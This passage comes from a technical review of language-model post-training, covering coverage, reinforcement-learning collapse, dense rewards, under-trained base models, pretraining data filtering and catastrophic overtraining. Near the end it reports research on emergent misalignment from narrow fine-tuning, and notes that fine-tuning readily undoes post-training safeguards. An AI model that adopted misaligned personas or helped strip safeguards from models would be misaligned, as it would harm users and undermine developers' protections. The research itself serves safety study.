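These results apply to models in which only the final layer changes, but the distinction is useful more widely. A dataset can be small even when the model generates an enormous number of responses, as in the sail problem, although in that case a program scored all of them. Good coverage mainly saves computation. It also saves labels when the algorithm scores whatever the model produces, as most current methods do.

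### How training changes coverage

Best-of-N always samples from the base model. Reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes at every step, so the model's coverage changes too.

Coverage can improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new pairs of responses, somebody labels them, and DPO updates the model. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the model closer to its target. The new model's responses are then more informative than the old one's, so the next batch reduces the error further. This may help explain why Oh and colleagues found it hard to beat a random choice among a model's own fresh responses.

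Let C now measure how well the base model's responses vary along the features that matter for the target, with higher values meaning worse coverage. Let R be the largest possible distance between the base model's parameters and the target's, and ε the error that remains in those parameters. (This is a different error from the shortfall in penalised reward, for which the best rate is 1/ε.) Leaving out constants, the number of labelled pairs needed is

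- C / ε² if all the pairs come from the base model;
- the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε) if each round uses the current model.

With C at 10,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.05, that is 4 million pairs against about 46,000. Sampling in rounds greatly reduces the number of pairs needed for precision, but it still requires initial coverage, because the first batch must contain at least about C pairs. Kim and colleagues describe a method that avoids this requirement by drawing half of the responses from a specially designed distribution, but designing it requires knowing the features of every possible response, which is unrealistic for text. Foster and colleagues' lower bound does not rule this method out, because it assumes that an algorithm has information only about the responses it has sampled.

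Training can also destroy coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but basic reinforcement learning drives that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. In the simple model they study, the push on a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A response with a probability of 60% and a reward 0.1 above average gets a push of 0.06. A better response, with a probability of 10% and a reward 0.2 above average, gets only 0.02 and falls behind. As it becomes rarer, the push weakens, and recovery can take exponentially many steps.

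A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final model is also too weak to stop the probability of the best response from falling close to zero during training. Huang and colleagues prove that periodically resetting the reference model to the current model helps, because each stage can then use a strong penalty and still make progress. Their proof of collapse concerns one constructed example, though they expect collapse to occur in practice as well. The example shows that a base model with good coverage does not guarantee efficient training.

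### Rewards for partial progress

All of this assumes that the model receives a reward only for a complete response. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculated how many checks training needs under that restriction, for models with fixed features and one correct response per prompt. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, the number of checks needed to reduce the error to ε grows as 1/α + 1/ε. For an error of 1%, that sum is 1,100 when α is one in 1,000 and just over a million when α is one in a million.

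If the base model does no better than chance, the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Checking each token as the model writes it makes the growth linear, just as checking each action makes the ten-step bug easy to fix. Foster and colleagues prove a related result, in which exploring token by token replaces coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. Their proof needs a further assumption about the form of the best model.

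Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect on two small tasks: producing a particular film quotation and solving one AIME problem. With a sparse reward, the model received credit only for complete success. The dense reward for the quotation depended on how many single-character edits separated the model's text from the target. For the AIME problem, another language model gave partial credit for five steps of the solution. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

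| Model and task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model after training to suppress the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

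Clay and colleagues' results support the claim that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that is rare in the base model. They conclude more broadly that it can teach behaviour with negligible support there, but even a 0.5% success rate would yield at least one success in 64 samples about a quarter of the time, and a 3.9% rate would do so 92% of the time. Where the researchers saw no successes before training, in 10,000 samples for the quotation or 128 for the AIME problem, dense rewards produced none either.

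A dense reward also gives the model information that a pass-or-fail check does not. Somebody had to work out the five steps for this problem, so the reward contained some of the information a demonstration would. That helped even the model with the suppressed answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the credit for either completing all five steps without reaching the right answer (117) or giving the near miss (118).

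## What happens when the base model is under-trained

If small datasets work by exploiting what pretraining supplied, they should fail when pretraining supplied too little. That fits the extreme case of no pretraining, where Olmo 3 7B with random weights never scored above 1.1% on grade-school mathematics, however long the program that adapted it. Partly trained models are more informative because they can fall short in different ways. A model may have too few parameters, too little training text, or plenty of text with almost nothing of one kind, such as worked mathematics. It may also have every skill that a task needs but never combine them. These problems need different remedies and are easy to mistake for one another.

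### Small models that got worse

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) is the Google study behind FLAN, the collection of instructions that OpenAI compared with its own demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on kinds of task they had held back. The two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, improved substantially, but the three with 8 billion or fewer did worse than before. The researchers suggested that learning the tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

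Size alone can't be the explanation. The same paper mentions a model with 140 million parameters that improved on unseen tasks after similar training, when its prompts included examples. The smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion) later learned to follow instructions too.

FLAN's small models differ from today's in several other ways. FLAN's fine-tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), roughly 22 times as many as LIMA's used in 15 passes over its data. Much of FLAN's data was academic exercises with short answers, and training for that long could shift a small model far towards them, especially as smaller models tend to need larger updates. Pretraining has also changed. SmolLM3 trained on nearly 4,000 tokens per parameter, and developers now mix instructions into late pretraining. Because all of this changed at once, the comparison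 doesn't show which difference matters most.

Models with very little pretraining benefit less clearly from instruction tuning. *CLASS-IT* (2025) applied it to BabyLMs, small models pretrained on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. The tuning helped somewhat when the researchers then fine-tuned the models for a particular task, but had no clear benefit otherwise. The tests covered grammar and facts, not conversation, so they may have missed some of what the tuning improved.

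### One model at successive checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and post-trained checkpoints along the way to find out how much text is enough. After only 4 billion tokens, or four per parameter, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well on GSM8K as the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although it used no worked solutions.

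Most of the gain at 4 billion tokens probably didn't come from learning the format, because Bansal and colleagues tested the original checkpoints with eight solved examples in the prompt, which demonstrate the format, and the trained ones with none. Even a 2% success rate would give 48% of questions at least one success with 32 responses to each question, the number used in this training.

This threshold is low, but it depends on the kind of text. About 20% of the pretraining mixture was mathematics, so the model had already seen about 800 million tokens of it, and the mixture also contained FLAN's instructions. The post-training was also large, with ten passes over about 80,000 questions and 32 responses to each question per pass, or nearly 26 million responses in total. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work early in pretraining, but it doesn't show how few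 examples an early checkpoint needs.

It was also unreliable at first. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed and others succeeded when only the random seed differed. In one pair of runs at 4 billion tokens, the training rewards were almost identical. But on held-out questions, the failed run's reward stopped at about 10%, the reward for correct formatting alone, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. The 18% figure comes from a successful run, so it overstates what a developer could count on.

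On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone performed worse than the standard sequence throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried to close the gap by pretraining a model with four times as many parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it than the smaller model had. They then pretrained a new 1-billion-parameter model on a fifth more text, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics. Its gains were substantially larger, and reinforcement learning alone now matched supervised fine-tuning. The added text therefore increased the gains from reinforcement learning when quadrupling the parameters had not, although over a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems and so closely resembled the test.

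Drawing more responses per problem also made little difference in a separate test on a finished model of the same size. Final accuracy was about the same with 64 responses as with 5, even on problems the model seldom solved.

These runs complicate Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Pass@32 fell slightly only when supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, perhaps because reinforcement learning then refined solutions the model had already seen instead of producing new ones. But 32 is a small number of attempts for detecting a loss of breadth, and an under-trained model has more room to improve at pass@32 than a finished one. Supervised fine-tuning on about 23 varied solutions to each question gave higher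 pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning, but it lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by several points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards well. Research on coverage would suggest this, although a model that starts higher will usually finish higher anyway. In the controlled reasoning tasks of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but within reach. Skills transferred to a rare context only when pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

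### Answers that a program cannot score

A model can also fail to earn rewards because the grading program cannot read its answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Every attempt to apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, failed because the model wrote long, tangential responses from which the program could not extract an answer.

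Reinforcement learning did work after some supervised fine-tuning, and the improvement carried over to a changed rule. Chu and colleagues trained the model with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, then tested it with the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule when it started from a checkpoint that had overfitted the original rule through too much supervised fine-tuning.

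The superficial alignment hypothesis explains the first failure well, because the base model lacked a usable format. The failure is only weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, since a model can receive zero reward either because it can't do the task or because it never states its answer clearly. The small reward for formatting may have helped Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints overcome the formatting problem.

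### Habits that pretraining left out

Two models can start with similar scores and respond very differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first, but after training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

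Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than both the small Llama model and Llama 3.1 70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters as Qwen. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

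They tested this by first fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached the wrong answer worked just as well. Filler text of the same length did not help, leaving Llama at 30% to 35%, so the benefit did not come simply from writing longer responses.

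This does not necessarily conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that reasoning has to support its answer, because a solution can test each attempt soundly and still reach a wrong answer. But the experiment does not show whether the demonstrations taught Llama new habits or made existing ones more common.

The habits are infrequent even in mathematical web pages, so Gandhi and colleagues selected documents that contained them, had a larger Qwen model rewrite these as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. This was only 8.3 million tokens, about 11 times as much text as LIMA, yet after reinforcement learning Llama matched Qwen. Continued pretraining on an equal amount of mathematics without the habits helped little. Since the same Qwen model rewrote both sets, its style alone can't explain the difference. Llama therefore lacked these specific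 habits and needed little text to gain them, at least for this one game.

Developers now try to fill such gaps on a much larger scale. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 500 billion tokens of whole software repositories, code changes and records of AI agents at work. They then used the same 100 billion tokens to fine-tune this model and a version without mid-training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software problems, the mid-trained model scored 62.8% and the other scored 55.8%.

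Even 100 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning did not close the gap with the mid-trained model, although that model had also had more training overall. In an earlier, shorter experiment, most of the benefit disappeared without the agent records, which made up only about a tenth of the mixture. Singhal and colleagues also took measurements on the base models, such as how well they predicted code or tracked changes to a file, but these did not predict the results reliably enough to choose between recipes. Pass@k worked as a predictor in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but it may not work for long tasks that a base model can hardly attempt.

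### Two skills that never combine

A model may be able to perform each step of a solution and still be unable to learn to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around to 0 after 9. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

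Qu fine-tuned three small models on F and G separately. All three then performed either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy on these problems before and after reinforcement learning, along with the results of preparing the models in other ways.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
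|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

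Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models when they had learned F and G only in isolation, but it did after they trained on 100 examples that combined the operations. For Qwen3, those examples raised accuracy to 6.4%, which provided enough successes for reinforcement learning to raise it to 45.2%. After 300 examples, Qwen3 already solved most problems, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.

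Gemma seems to be an exception, because it rose from 0% to 47.6% without any mixed examples. Qu checked its training prompts and found that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. If that means six successes in 128,000 attempts, the same success rate would give about a 64% chance of no successes in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems. The initial score of 0% therefore reflected too few test attempts to detect Gemma's rare successes, which were enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

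As with Yuan and colleagues' models, the outcome depends on whether a complete solution ever appears during training. This is close to what research on coverage predicts, and it counts against calling a capability latent merely because the model has each of its parts.

The rows without separate training on G are harder to interpret. After 300 mixed examples, these models almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly within a longer problem. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Whether a model has a skill evidently depends on how someone asks for it, and Qu acknowledges that testing the parts separately may be no more informative than counting complete solutions.

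These models had been fully pretrained, so they were not under-trained in the ordinary sense. Supervised fine-tuning on single operations may have taught them to stop after one. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do with a model in this state, but not how often pretraining produces one.

### Knowledge removed from pretraining

Facts provide a cleaner test of missing data, because researchers can delete one subject from the training text and leave the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a sensitive area of biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it, 400 times as much text as LIMA used. By contrast, several hundred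 steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

This difference is to be expected if most post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. A little fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that is already in the weights, but it has to teach the model anything it never learned. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to work with them.

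Removing a subject from the training data slows learning about it more in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text token by token instead of by whole documents. For their largest models, this was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning about medicine. Yet they could still align the models on medical topics. Together, these results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for factual knowledge.

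Some base models, however, are harder to fine-tune than ones that only lack the relevant knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made such text less predictable to the model. To match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one with filtering alone. Both models lacked the medical knowledge, so the amount of data needed also depends on how easily the weights can change in the required direction.

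Gaps in the pretraining data should affect a model's character as well as its factual knowledge. On the persona account, training on a few examples of bad behaviour will affect other behaviour less if pretraining gave the model little to connect them to. A small synthetic experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) is consistent with this. As the researchers put more of a misaligned variant into the pretraining data, eight steps of narrow fine-tuning affected other domains more. For the harder of two tasks, the change in other domains rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change in the trained domain.

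Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. This may be because larger models have clearer representations of character for the examples to act on. But the misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had almost mastered the narrow task, so the length of fine-tuning also matters.

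### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, although all these failures suggest it should help, or at least do no harm. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, where they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early open model, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and only about as well as one from 1.5 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

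The effect is modest, and it did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. The checkpoints also came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, which could have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero for each amount of training text.

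Adding the same amount of random noise to the finished weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining. As pretraining lengthened, the loss after adding noise fell at first, because the improvement in the base model outweighed the extra damage, and then rose once it no longer did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task.

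A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose pretraining teaches a network with two d-by-d weight matrices to imitate a linear rule, and the network learns the rule's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But the feature also gives noise something to distort. If each weight receives random noise with standard deviation γ, the expected extra damage is 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature therefore makes the disturbed network worse whenever

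2dγ² > σ.

With d at 100 and γ at 0.05, the left side is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 removes an error of 4 and exposes the network to damage of 1, so even the disturbed model improves. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes an error of only 0.04 and exposes the network to damage of 0.1, so the base model improves but the disturbed model gets worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task, and show that penalising movement away from the starting weights postpones the problem but somewhat reduces performance on the new task.

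Later studies suggest that the damage is avoidable. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) connects it to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move, and finds that overtrained models learn new features and forget old ones more readily. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes pretraining to make checkpoints less sensitive to later updates. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same OLMo-1B checkpoints and tests two methods, switching gradually from pretraining to instruction data and continuing to mix in some pretraining text. Both reduced the effect, and on one of the two instruction datasets the best result came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. SmolLM3 was trained on more tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B and also became a capable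 assistant, although an earlier checkpoint might have done better.

Most explanations of why small datasets reshape a model's behaviour do not predict this failure. If post-training only selects a format, elicits an ability or reweights responses, a better base model should lead to an equally good or better assistant. Research on coverage does allow for extra training making a model a worse starting point, as in Chen and colleagues' graph puzzle, but there the model assigned less probability to rare solutions, which is different from becoming fragile. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity implies the opposite of this failure, that a larger pretraining dataset should protect what the model learned from it. Their experiments are more consistent with the failure, since checkpoints with more pretraining also changed faster when fine-tuning began.

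Theories about the weights come closer to explaining the reversal. In the kernel view, two equally capable base models could respond very differently to the same data if their gradients differ. This allows for an effect of overtraining but doesn't predict one, and the steady fall in intrinsic dimension during RoBERTa's pretraining would suggest that fine-tuning keeps getting easier. Of the theories considered here, only Springer and colleagues' model predicts the reversal, because it includes what fine-tuning damages as well as what it adds.
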